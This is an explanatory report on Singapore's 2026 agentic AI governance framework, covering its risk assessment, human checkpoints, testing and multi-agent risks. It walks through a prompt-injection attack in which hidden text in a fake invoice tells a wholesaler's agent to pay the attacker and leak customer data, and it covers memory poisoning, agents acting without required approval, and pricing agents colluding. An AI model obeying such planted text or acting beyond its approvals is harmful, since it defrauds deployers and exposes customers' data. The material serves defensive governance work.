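# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

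## Singapore's framework and what an AI agent is

On 22 January 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, which are software systems that plan and take actions over several steps to reach a user's goal. If a customer wants a refund, a chatbot can draft a reply, while an agent can look up the order, pay the refund and send the reply. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Teo's ministry, MDDI, gives this difference as the reason for new guidance. It says that agents may have access to sensitive data and can change their surroundings, for example by making a payment, and so may take unauthorised or mistaken actions.

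The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework, building on its earlier, more general AI guidance. IMDA is an agency under the ministry that promotes and regulates Singapore's information, communications and media industries. According to MDDI, IMDA was formed on 1 October 2016, when the government restructured two older authorities. The framework is for deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, such as a bank that writes its own agent or a retailer that buys one from a vendor. Following it is voluntary. *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, places it alongside Singapore's other "non-binding, best-practice" AI guidelines.

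IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives organisations advice in four parts. An organisation should first assess and bound the risks by choosing tasks that suit an agent and limiting what the agent can reach and decide. It should make humans meaningfully accountable by dividing responsibilities clearly and setting checkpoints where the agent must stop for human approval. It should apply technical controls and processes by designing in safeguards, testing the agent before launch and monitoring it afterwards. Finally, it should enable users to act responsibly by telling them what the agent can do and training those who have to oversee it. IMDA expects organisations to repeat these steps. For instance, if monitoring finds an anomaly, they should go back to the risk assessment and tighten the limits.

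IMDA insists that humans remain accountable for what agents do, but accepts that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". Much of the guidance is therefore about where people should focus their limited attention and what safeguards to use when no one is monitoring an agent.

### Versions

IMDA calls the framework a "living document" and asked for feedback and case studies from the start. It launched version 1.0 in January and released version 1.5, which is about twice as long, on 20 May 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies. In *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia highlighted two additions. The first is more than ten case studies of real deployments. The second is a set of new practices for systems of several agents, for agents bought from third parties, and for automation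 bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has worked well before.

IMDA updated the text again on 5 June without changing the version number. The 20 May edition listed the automation company Dayos and the bank OCBC as its examples of risk assessment, and the visible change in June is a third example, the drug maker MSD. Organisations submit these case studies themselves, so most record what a company reports about its own system. They are good evidence of how a deployer interprets the advice, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

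At the launch, MDDI promised guidelines for testing agents. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that IMDA announced a starter kit for this on 14 October. According to Tan (2026) in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, the government had told Parliament a week earlier that it was reviewing how to adapt and strengthen its existing frameworks for more autonomous agents.

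### The components of an agent

IMDA acknowledges that experts do not agree on a definition of an AI agent, so it describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user defines. The framework covers only agents built on generative AI models. It excludes agents that follow fixed rules, which have existed for much longer.

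Version 1.5 divides an agent into eight components. To see what each one does, suppose customers complain that a company's login page rejects valid passwords, and the company asks a software engineering agent to find and fix the fault.

The model is the agent's central language model, which interprets the request and works out a response. Like any language model, it can hallucinate, or present false content as fact, such as the name of a file that does not exist. The instructions are natural-language text that sets the agent's role and limits. Here, the role might be to maintain the website, and one limit might be to leave the payment code alone. Memory holds information from earlier sessions or outside sources, perhaps a note on how engineers repaired a similar fault last year. A simple chatbot may also have a model, instructions and memory.

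The system is an agent because it can plan and act. Planning and reasoning is the model's capacity to set out the steps a task needs, such as finding the code that checks passwords, reproducing the error, changing the code and running the tests. Tools are functions that let the agent read or affect other systems, such as a file search, a database query or a payment. A language model on its own only produces output, so it names a tool and supplies the inputs, and the software around it runs the function and returns the result. The model then uses that result to choose its next step. The login agent may repeat this loop dozens of times, editing a file, running a test that fails and trying something else.

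The same loop lets attackers influence the agent, because the model reads whatever its tools return. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in that material, such as a web page or bug report, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

Protocols are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with each other. The framework's two main examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which connects agents to other agents. A common protocol saves developers work. Without one, connecting ten agents to twenty tools may require 200 separate connectors. With one, each agent and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 30 implementations.

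Version 1.5 also mentions newer protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google for agents that shop and pay. Google is also among the firms that IMDA thanks for contributing to the guidance. In Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI*, a Google Cloud director welcomed the framework and pointed to A2A and Google's payments protocol.

In version 1.0, IMDA stopped at these six components. Version 1.5 adds controls, and logging and monitoring. Controls come in three main forms:

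- Access controls limit what the agent may see, use or change.
- Guardrails check its behaviour before, during or after an action, and can catch an unsafe instruction or a breach of policy.
- Human approvals require a person to review an action or agree to it.

Logging and monitoring records the agent's actions, decisions and interactions, so that people can trace a fault and establish who was responsible.

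Version 1.0 already recommended that organisations apply safeguards of this sort to agents, but Version 1.5 counts them among the normal components of an agent. In the login agent example, the model may fail to follow an instruction to leave the payment code alone, whereas an access control that withholds permission to change those files protects them even if the model tries to edit them.

### Several agents working together

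Many systems use more than one agent, and IMDA describes three simple arrangements. In a sequential system, agents work one after another, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input. One agent could diagnose the login fault, a second could write the repair and a third could test it. In one of the case studies, PwC Singapore describes a report-drafting system with three agents that work mainly in this way, but go back to earlier steps when a draft needs more material or a different structure.

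In a supervisor system, one agent coordinates several specialists and calls on them as it would any other tool. It might request a test, check the result and send the repair back for another attempt. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand over to one another when needed, so several could each pursue a different explanation of the fault. IMDA suggests that a sequence suits a well-defined task with clear steps and that a more open-ended inquiry may benefit from a swarm. It notes that some tasks need a mixture.

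In the January version of the framework, IMDA gave a performance reason for using several agents, which is that they can specialise and work in parallel. In the May version it added a safety reason, which is that an organisation can set each agent's tools and permissions separately. For example, the agent that reads customers' bug reports, where an attacker could hide a prompt injection, doesn't need permission to change code. But a system with several agents is harder to check. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo argued that tests of agentic systems have to cover the intermediate steps as well as the final output, including how the agents reason and how the system coordinates them.

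### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same components can differ greatly in what they can do, and IMDA describes the difference in terms of action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and how much humans are involved.

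An agent's action-space grows as it gains access to more systems. In the narrowest case, its tools run only in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they cannot affect anything else. With wider access, it can use the organisation's internal systems, and then other parties' services. Its action-space also depends on whether it can only read from a system or can write to it as well. The broadest case in the framework is the computer use agent, which operates a computer and browser by scrolling, clicking and typing. It can do nearly anything a person could do at the same machine, and its developers do not have to define a tool for each action.

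Autonomy depends partly on how the deployer words the task. An agent that must follow a detailed standard operating procedure has few decisions to make, while one that may use its own judgement can draw up its own plan. Most business systems, IMDA observes, combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The other influence is human involvement, for which IMDA gives four levels, citing work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

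- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent stops for approval only when something fails or a step is critical, for example when it is about to delete a database or pay out more than a set amount.
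- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The middle levels have no sharp boundary between them. A payment of any size is a significant step under collaboration, but only a large one is critical when the agent operates and the human approves, and the deployer decides what counts as large. Version 1.5 also loosens the strictest level slightly. The human "directs and approves" every step in version 1.0 but reviews and approves in version 1.5, which leaves more of the initiative with the agent.

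IMDA illustrates both scales with a software engineering agent in four configurations:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

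The agents in all four cells could use the same language model. Which cell an agent falls in depends on its tools, permissions, instructions and approvals, which the deployer largely controls, even if it bought the model from somebody else. If the agent at the bottom left were given the faulty login page, the worst likely result would be a wrong diagnosis that wastes an engineer's afternoon. The agent at the bottom right could release a wrong repair to customers before anyone had read it.

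IMDA's risk assessment method also separates the two scales, treating the scope of an agent's actions as a factor in how severe a failure would be and its autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. The separation is imperfect, since access to external systems counts towards both severity and likelihood. An agent on the open web can damage other people's systems and is also more exposed to prompt injection. Still, the separation gives a deployer two ways to reduce risk. Removing the login agent's permission to deploy code limits the harm from a bad repair, and requiring an engineer to approve each change makes a bad repair less likely to get through.

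## What the framework adds to Singapore's 2020 and 2024 AI frameworks

The advice to weigh the severity of a failure against its likelihood goes back to the 2020 framework, which Singapore wrote for AI that predicts, classifies or recommends. Singapore added a framework for generative AI in 2024. IMDA presents the 2026 framework as building on both and accepts that the risks of agents are "familiar", because an agent is still software with a language model inside it.

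### The 2020 framework

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, published the 2020 framework. IMDA serves as the PDPC by law, so the same agency is behind all three frameworks. The first edition, PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), developed from a June 2018 discussion paper. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), added examples from companies.

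PDPC was thinking mainly of machine learning models, which learn from past data to do a particular job, such as scoring loan applications. Its two principles were that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric, meaning that people's well-being and safety come first.

The guidance covers four areas. Internal governance covers who in the company is responsible for each stage of an AI project. Mastercard, for example, sent projects it rated high-risk to a council that included its chief data, privacy and information security officers. Human involvement is how much control people keep over decisions. Operations management covers the data and the model, including where the data came from, whether it is biased, and whether the company can explain and trace the results. Stakeholder communication means telling customers that a product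 uses AI and giving them a way to contest its decisions.

For human involvement, PDPC describes three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop:** the AI only recommends, and a person decides. A doctor might ask an AI system for possible diagnoses and then choose one.
- **Human over the loop:** the AI runs under supervision, and a person can adjust it or take over, as a driver can change the route that a navigation system has planned.
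- **Human out of the loop:** the AI decides and nobody can override it, as when an online shop recommends products automatically.

To choose between them, a company rates both the probability and the severity of harm from a decision as high or low, which gives a matrix of four cells. Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, did this for its decisions about which driver gets which trip. A poor match might make a passenger wait, but Grab judged that it would often do little or no harm to life, so it rated the severity as low. The company also considered whether human review was feasible. It makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute, so if each check took ten seconds, over 800 people would have to work at once to review them all. Grab left humans out of the loop and reviewed the model's overall performance instead.

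Higher stakes can lead a company to choose a different oversight arrangement. DBS, a Singapore bank, considered the same matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and put a human over the loop, Computer Weekly reported. But PDPC does not assign an arrangement to each cell, so a company whose system rarely fails but causes grave harm when it does has to choose one itself. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises only that a person should be able to take control or, where that is impossible, that the system should be able to shut down safely.

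### The 2024 framework

This method fits generative AI less well, since a chatbot can produce an endless variety of outputs and most of them are not decisions about anyone. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), a joint publication with IMDA, extends the 2020 principles to models that create text, images and other media. Singapore set up the foundation to develop open-source tools for testing AI. In its view, generative AI reinforces old problems such as bias and adds new ones, including hallucination and copyright infringement. The framework has nine dimensions:

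- **Accountability:** dividing responsibility among the companies that build and supply a system.
- **Data:** using good training data and dealing fairly with personal and copyright material.
- **Trusted development and deployment:** adopting safety practices and disclosing them on a kind of "food label" for models.
- **Incident reporting:** telling the right people when something goes wrong.
- **Testing and assurance:** having independent testers check systems.
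- **Security:** protecting models against new kinds of attack.
- **Content provenance:** showing where content came from, for instance with digital watermarks on AI-generated images.
- **Safety and alignment research:** improving methods for keeping models in line with human intentions.
- **AI for public good:** widening access to AI and helping workers to adapt.

PDPC's 2020 framework is for companies that deploy AI. The 2024 framework is for a supply chain of model developers, application deployers and cloud providers, as well as policymakers and researchers. Each party's responsibility depends on how much it controls. Cloud companies already divide security duties with their customers this way, and the 2024 framework proposes that model developers lead a similar division for AI. A deployer that downloads an open model, for example, should get it from a reputable platform in case someone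 has tampered with it. No single deployer could carry out some of the other proposals, such as accrediting testers or studying no-fault insurance, so the framework is partly an agenda for governments and industry.

The 2024 framework barely mentions agents. The closest it comes is a passage that lists "long horizon planning", along with autonomous replication, among the potentially dangerous abilities that testers should try to detect early. Two years later, IMDA's agentic framework listed planning as a standard component of an agent.

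Singapore also published tools to go with its frameworks. A self-assessment guide let companies compare their practices with the 2020 framework. The AI Verify software toolkit helps companies test AI systems against governance principles, and a later starter kit covers safety and reliability tests for applications built on language models. Version 1.5 still refers deployers to that starter kit but tells them to adapt their testing for agents.

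### The three frameworks compared

A shop could handle refunds with a predictive model that rates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, a chatbot that drafts replies, and an agent that pays the refund. The three frameworks differ mainly because each takes one of these systems as its standard case.

| | 2020 framework | 2024 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System assumed** | A model that predicts, classifies or recommends | A generative model and the applications built on it | One or more agents that plan and use tools |
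| **Unit of risk** | A decision about a person or organisation | A generated output | An action, or a chain of actions |
| **Who is addressed** | Organisations deploying AI at scale | Model developers, deployers, cloud providers and policymakers | Organisations deploying agents, whether built or bought |
| **Role of the human** | In, over or out of the loop for a type of decision | Mainly giving feedback in training and testing the model | Approving actions at checkpoints within a task |
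| **Testing** | The model's accuracy, bias, robustness and repeatability | Benchmarks, adversarial testing and independent testers | The whole workflow, including tool use, with agents alone and together |
| **Information for users** | Whether AI is in use, how a decision affects them and how to contest it | How developers made and tested the model, and where content came from | What the agent may do, what data it uses, whom to contact and what users must do themselves |

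The 2026 framework keeps all four of PDPC's areas. The advice on internal governance becomes a set of duties for executives, product teams, security teams and users. The matrix becomes a longer list of factors that affect the impact and likelihood of a failure, and the advice on customers becomes advice on informing and training the people who use agents. Operations management has changed most. PDPC devoted much of it to preparing training data and choosing between candidate models, but a company that rents a finished language model can't do either. IMDA concentrates instead on the controls around the model.

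The guidance on human involvement is also more detailed. In 2020, a company picked one level of human involvement for each type of decision. An agent may take dozens of steps in a single task, so IMDA advises deployers to place checkpoints at the risky ones. In PDPC's terms, a human might be out of the loop while the refund agent looks up the order and in the loop when it pays. IMDA also wants deployers to check that approvers are still exercising judgement, whereas PDPC offered no advice on reviewers who approve too readily.

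### Which safeguards are new

In 2026, IMDA made reversibility part of the main risk assessment and a reason to require approval before an agent acts. PDPC had earlier mentioned it in a footnote to the matrix, as a further factor that companies might consider, and again in its advice on customers. A lender, for instance, could tell a rejected applicant that it would reconsider if the applicant supplied more evidence of creditworthiness. PDPC was concerned with whether a person could get a decision changed, while IMDA is more concerned with whether anyone can undo what the agent has done. An agent that schedules a meeting for the wrong day can reschedule it, but it cannot take back an email to an outside party. Version 1.5 adds that an action may also be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

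Limits on tools are a more substantial addition. PDPC knew that a model's results could "trigger actions", but in the systems it described, the surrounding application generally determined which result led to which action. An agent's model makes that choice as it works, so the deployer has to decide which tools it can use. Since version 1.0, IMDA has recommended giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web.

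IMDA also advises giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. The earlier frameworks had little need for this, since a model that scores loan applications, for example, does not log in to other systems.

Testing has to change because an agent can reach a correct result through bad steps. PDPC recommended testing a model on data not used in training, comparing its results across demographic groups and trying faulty inputs. The 2024 framework relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and answers, and on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. AI Verify Foundation conceded that both "fall far short" of a robust assessment.

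Suppose the refund agent pays the right customer the right amount, but opens another customer's file on the way. A test of only the final result would miss this mistake. IMDA therefore recommends checking whether the agent called the right tools, in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions, and whether it asked for approval when company policy required it. Testers should repeat the tests, because an agent can behave differently when given the same input. PDPC had anticipated part of this problem when it suggested testing a warehouse robot with different obstacles and with workers in shirts of different colours, in case it had learned to avoid only people in white lab coats.

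IMDA warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks from which new employees learn, and that a company may then have nobody who can carry out a critical process by hand when an agent fails. The earlier frameworks address staff skills but not this risk. PDPC's 2020 framework asks companies to train staff to interpret AI results, and the 2024 framework calls for retraining workers as technology changes their jobs.

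### Whether new guidance was needed

In Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026), April Chin, co-chief executive of the AI testing company Resaro, called the framework the "first authoritative resource" on the specific risks of agents and said that it "fills a critical gap in policy guidance". Chin is not a neutral judge, since Resaro sells AI testing and IMDA thanks the company for helping with version 1.5. The best argument against her claim draws on IMDA's own statements that the risks are familiar and that transparency, accountability and fairness still apply. If so, deployers could arguably have worked from the older frameworks.

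The old safeguards may come too late for agents. When a chatbot hallucinates a refund policy, somebody may notice the error before relying on it, but an agent with the same fault may pay out money before anyone has checked its output.

If the shop had followed only the 2020 and 2024 frameworks before launching its refund agent, it might have rated a wrong refund as low in severity and left humans out of the loop. It would have tested the agent's replies for false or offensive statements, told customers that they were dealing with AI, and let them ask for a human review. These steps are sensible, but the shop would have assessed only the decision it had in mind, whether to pay a refund. Depending on its tools, the agent might also be able to change delivery addresses or pay out any amount.

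An attacker could exploit those extra powers with a prompt injection. PDPC's main suggestion against people who manipulate a chatbot was an acceptable use policy, but an attacker can plant instructions on a web page without being a user of the service. The 2024 framework recommends filters that detect unsafe prompts, which would help. It has no advice on restricting an agent's tools in case a malicious prompt gets through.

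The shop might even have concluded that the 2020 framework did not apply. PDPC excluded organisations that were only deploying updated off-the-shelf software that now happened to include AI. A company can easily acquire an agent this way, when a vendor adds one to a customer service package. The 2026 framework explicitly covers agents from third parties.

Still, a capable security team could have filled many of these gaps. Least privilege is a long-established rule for software, and PDPC's footnote would have prompted a careful reader to think about reversibility. Before 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had also drafted guidance on securing agents, and GovTech, the government's technology agency, had written a framework for agent risks. IMDA drew on both in version 1.0, and Chin's word "first" is accurate only if one discounts them. IMDA's main contribution was to combine this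 technical advice with guidance on responsibility, human approval and training, in a form that managers as well as engineers could use.

Deployers still need the older frameworks. IMDA warns that agents may take biased actions, for instance in hiring, but its list of new things to test covers task completion, compliance with policy, tool use and robustness, and omits fairness. PDPC gives more specific help in the 2020 framework, describing how pymetrics, which assesses job applicants, applied a US guideline called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a model that selects 50 out of 100 qualified men must also select at least 40 out of 100 qualified women. An agent that screens applicants could use every tool correctly and still fail that test.

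## The risks the framework identifies

IMDA asks deployers to look out for five types of harmful outcomes, one of which includes biased hiring. It separates these outcomes from their sources, which are the parts of an agent where a failure can begin.

### Five harmful outcomes

- Erroneous actions are plain mistakes, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code. How much they matter depends on the action. A wrong date for a medical appointment may affect a patient's health, and flawed code may give an attacker a way in.
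- Unauthorised actions go beyond the agent's authority. The typical case is an agent that acts without seeking an approval that its user, company policy or a standard procedure requires.
- Biased or unfair actions carry a language model's biases into decisions about people or firms, for instance when an agent selects vendors or pays out grants.
- Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data. An attacker may trick the agent into revealing it, or the agent may fail to recognise that a document is confidential. Agents generally have access to more data than chatbots do, and they can wrongly change records as well as leak them.
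- Disruption to connected systems happens when an agent damages or overloads other software, for example by deleting the code behind a live service or flooding another company's system with requests.

The categories overlap, but the first two, erroneous and unauthorised actions, can occur separately. An agent that pays the right supplier the right amount without the required approval has made an unauthorised payment but no error. If it pays S$480 on a S$408 bill, and that amount is well within its limit, it has made an error while staying within its authority.

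IMDA does not rank the five outcomes or estimate how often each occurs. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which sorts AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The EU needs these tiers because its legal duties depend on them. IMDA's guide is voluntary, so IMDA can leave the ranking to each deployer, and it provides a list of factors for scoring a use case. The lack of frequency estimates is a bigger gap, because deployers have to judge how likely each failure is without any figures from IMDA.

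### Where a failure begins

According to IMDA, the familiar faults of software and language models can cause harm in new ways through an agent's planning, tools and protocols. An agent may make an unworkable plan or stray from a good one. It may call a tool that does not exist or give the right tool the wrong input. It may also connect to an untrustworthy MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents) whose code sends the user's data to someone else.

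Imagine a wholesaler whose agent deals with suppliers. It reads their e-mails and replies to them, and it pays their invoices. Some suppliers ship goods straight to the wholesaler's customers, so the agent can also query the customer database for delivery addresses. Company policy requires the finance manager to approve any payment above S$5,000. Each of the five outcomes could begin in any of the three components:

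| | Planning | Tools | Protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Erroneous action** | Mistakes a quotation for an invoice and decides to pay it | Enters S$4,080 instead of S$408 | A faulty server drops the currency code, so the agent pays in the wrong currency |
| **Unauthorised action** | Takes a supplier's remark for the manager's approval | Uses a payment tool that does not check the S$5,000 limit | A server accepts payment requests without checking which agent sent them |
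| **Biased action** | Decides to pay large suppliers first and keep small ones waiting | Runs extra fraud checks only on suppliers with foreign names | Relies on an outside rating service whose scores disadvantage new firms |
| **Data breach** | Decides that a supplier needs a customer's full order history | Omits the order number from a query and retrieves every customer's address | An untrustworthy server copies query results to an outsider |
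| **Disruption** | Keeps retrying a plan that cannot work | Deletes customer records it meant to read | A misconfigured connection sends each request hundreds of times |

### From an e-mail to a payment or a leak

Suppose a supplier sends a genuine invoice for S$8,000 and adds that the finance manager "agreed to this last week". The manager agreed to the price but has not yet approved the payment. The agent takes the remark as the approval it needs and pays. The supplier is honest and the amount is correct, but the payment is unauthorised. This is a planning error, close to what IMDA calls "semantic misalignment", in which an agent misinterprets what its user wants.

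The same supplier then asks where to deliver order 4471. The agent queries the database but leaves out the order number, so it gets back the name, address and telephone number of everyone awaiting a delivery. It pastes the whole list into its reply, so the wholesaler leaks personal data even though nobody attacked it.

An attacker can produce both results on purpose. He sends an invoice that imitates the supplier's and adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has a new bank account, that the manager has approved all outstanding invoices, and that the agent should pay them today. A person would see nothing odd, but the software extracts all the text and passes it to the model. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the agent pays the attacker using its own valid credentials, and the payment looks normal to the bank. The attacker could also add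 a hidden line telling the agent to include the customer list in its reply "to confirm deliveries".

The cause matters when the wholesaler chooses a defence. A filter for suspicious instructions might catch the attacker's invoice, but the honest supplier's e-mail contains nothing suspicious. If the payment system blocks any transfer above S$5,000 until the manager approves it, it stops the S$8,000 payment in the honest case and any equally large one in the attack. This limit would not stop the attacker from collecting several smaller payments or prevent the leaks.

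### Threat modelling and taint tracing

IMDA recommends looking for such routes before launch through threat modelling, which means working out systematically how an attacker could compromise a system. For details, it refers deployers to an addendum on securing agentic AI by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which published a draft in October 2025 and the final version in June 2026.

A threat model describes each attack as a sequence of actions. For the wholesaler, an attacker might learn a supplier's name and send a false invoice containing hidden text, which the agent reads before replacing the stored bank details and paying. This sequence shows several points where the wholesaler could interrupt the attack, which an entry such as "payment fraud" in a list of risks would not. For example, the wholesaler could require a telephone call to the supplier before anyone or anything changes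 bank details.

IMDA names three common threats to agents. Memory poisoning plants false information that the agent stores and uses later. Tool misuse is the use of a legitimate function, such as payment, for a harmful purpose. Privilege compromise lets an attacker use access rights they should not have.

For complicated systems, IMDA suggests taint tracing, which maps where untrusted data can travel. The wholesaler would first mark as tainted everything that outsiders can write, including the text of e-mails and their attachments. It would then trace that text into the model's working context, and from there to the database queries, replies, payments and agent memory it can influence. Every place where tainted text can influence a consequential action needs a control.

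Such a map can reveal routes that are easy to overlook. If the agent saves the false bank details to memory, the attack may succeed a month later, when the agent pays a genuine invoice and the malicious e-mail is no longer in its context. To prevent leaks, the wholesaler might stop the agent from sending replies, but data can still leave through the payment tool. A bank transfer usually carries a short reference for the recipient, and an attacker could have the agent write a customer's details there.

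Taint tracing is less precise for agents than for conventional software. A conventional program combines data by fixed rules, so an engineer can tell which results depend on a tainted value. In a language model, any text in the context may influence any part of the output. It is therefore safest to assume that everything the agent does after reading a supplier's e-mail is tainted, which for the wholesaler's agent is nearly everything it does. The map becomes more useful if the wholesaler splits the work between two agents, so that the one that reads e-mail passes only an invoice number and an amount to the one that pays.

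The method also takes skill and good records. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, judge threat modelling "highly complex", especially for developers without security training. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) told CSA during its consultation that taint tracing depends on rich and timely telemetry, the activity records that systems produce. CrowdStrike also recommended collecting those records in a single data layer, which is the kind of product it sells, but its point about telemetry holds because a company that does not record what its agent read cannot check its map against what happened. Threat modelling also starts from an attacker, so it may miss the case of the honest supplier whose remark the agent misunderstood.

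### GovTech's risk register

In their paper, Khoo and Foo of GovTech set out a simpler alternative, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. It starts from what an agent can do, such as browse the internet, run code or carry out business transactions. They reason that many tools provide the same capability, and that new tools appear too quickly for anyone to write rules for each one.

An organisation keeps a register of risks. Each entry must identify the element of the system that the risk arises from (a component, a design choice or a capability), the failure mode, and the resulting hazard, such as a data breach or fraud. There are three failure modes: the agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For the wholesaler, an entry might be that a criminal uses a false invoice to trick the agent (manipulation), which can make payments (capability),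 into sending him money (fraud). Each risk comes with suggested controls at three levels, from mandatory ones to best practices for high-risk systems.

Developers then score each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and the organisation sets the minimum scores at which it will act. Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. The first researches topics on the web, and 38 risks in their draft register apply to it. With thresholds of three for impact and four for likelihood, ten remain, and the team has to consider 17 controls. One of the ten is prompt injection through malicious websites, which scores four for impact and five for likelihood. The second agent builds web apps for people who cannot program. Of the 48 risks that apply to it, 25 remain, partly because it can do more than the first agent and partly because its owner has lowered the likelihood threshold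 to three.

This gives developers the ranking that IMDA leaves out, but the scores are still judgements. Khoo and colleagues rate the app builder's likelihood of deleting a database at four out of five, although they describe such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". Another team might reasonably have chosen two, which would have dropped the risk from the list. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not evaluated the method empirically.

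Scoring risks one at a time can also miss those that arise from combined capabilities. The wholesaler's agent can read e-mail, query a database and send replies. Each capability may look acceptable on its own, but together they let a stranger ask for the customer list and receive it. Khoo and colleagues list such combinations among the risks that commonly remain after an organisation has applied its controls. Taint tracing is better at finding them because it follows data from one capability to the next.

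### Speed, compounding errors and several agents

In version 1.5, IMDA added a discussion of risks that grow with a system's speed and complexity. The first is that people cannot keep up with the system. An agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds makes 360 payments an hour, so a manager who checks hourly may find several hundred mistakes. Asking her to approve every payment invites automation bias.

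An error in one step can also carry over into later ones. IMDA gives the example of an agent that hallucinates an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Longer tasks are more likely to fail, even when the error rate per step is small. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, assuming that errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one. At 95 per cent per step, the task succeeds about 36 per cent of the time.

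Adding agents makes both problems worse and may create new ones. Agents that work together often share context and memory, so sensitive data can reach an agent with weaker protection. IMDA also describes several risks that come from the group:

- Agent sprawl is the spread of agents that nobody manages centrally. The wholesaler might replace its payment agent and forget to remove the old one, which keeps its access to the bank account.
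- Miscoordination occurs when agents understand the same task differently and work towards different results.
- Conflict occurs when agents have incompatible goals. A customer service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them.
- Collusion is behaviour that looks coordinated although nobody told the agents to cooperate, as when competitors' pricing agents settle on high prices.
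- Emergent behaviour is anything the group does that tests of each agent would not have predicted. If each of five agents can respond to a situation in three ways, the group has 243 possible combinations of responses. With ten agents it has 59,049.

IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent. Its main source, a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, is more definite. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six ways in which a group can fail, two of which IMDA does not list separately. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's mistakes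 instead of checking them independently.

Both matter because IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents. Suppose the wholesaler's payment agent misses 5 per cent of false invoices, and a second agent that checks its work also misses 5 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25 per cent of false invoices get past both. If the two agents use the same model and miss the same tricks, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent, and the second agent would increase confidence in the checks without catching any more false invoices.

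Reid and colleagues consider only agents inside one organisation, which can control how it configures them all. IMDA points out that testing becomes harder when agents deal with other companies' agents, whose workings a deployer cannot inspect. One risk of such dealings is that the agents collude on prices.

### Evidence on collusion

Economists had studied the problem in simpler pricing algorithms before language models could set prices. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), simulated a market in which competing firms repeatedly set prices. Each firm used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. The algorithms could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

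Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of zero means full competition, and a gain of 100 per cent means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. If competition yields a profit of 100 and monopoly yields 150, a gain of 80 per cent means a profit of 140. The algorithms typically reached gains of 70 to 90 per cent. They also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Economists look for this pattern in cartels because it makes undercutting unprofitable. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, which is a reason to doubt that they would do so in a real market.

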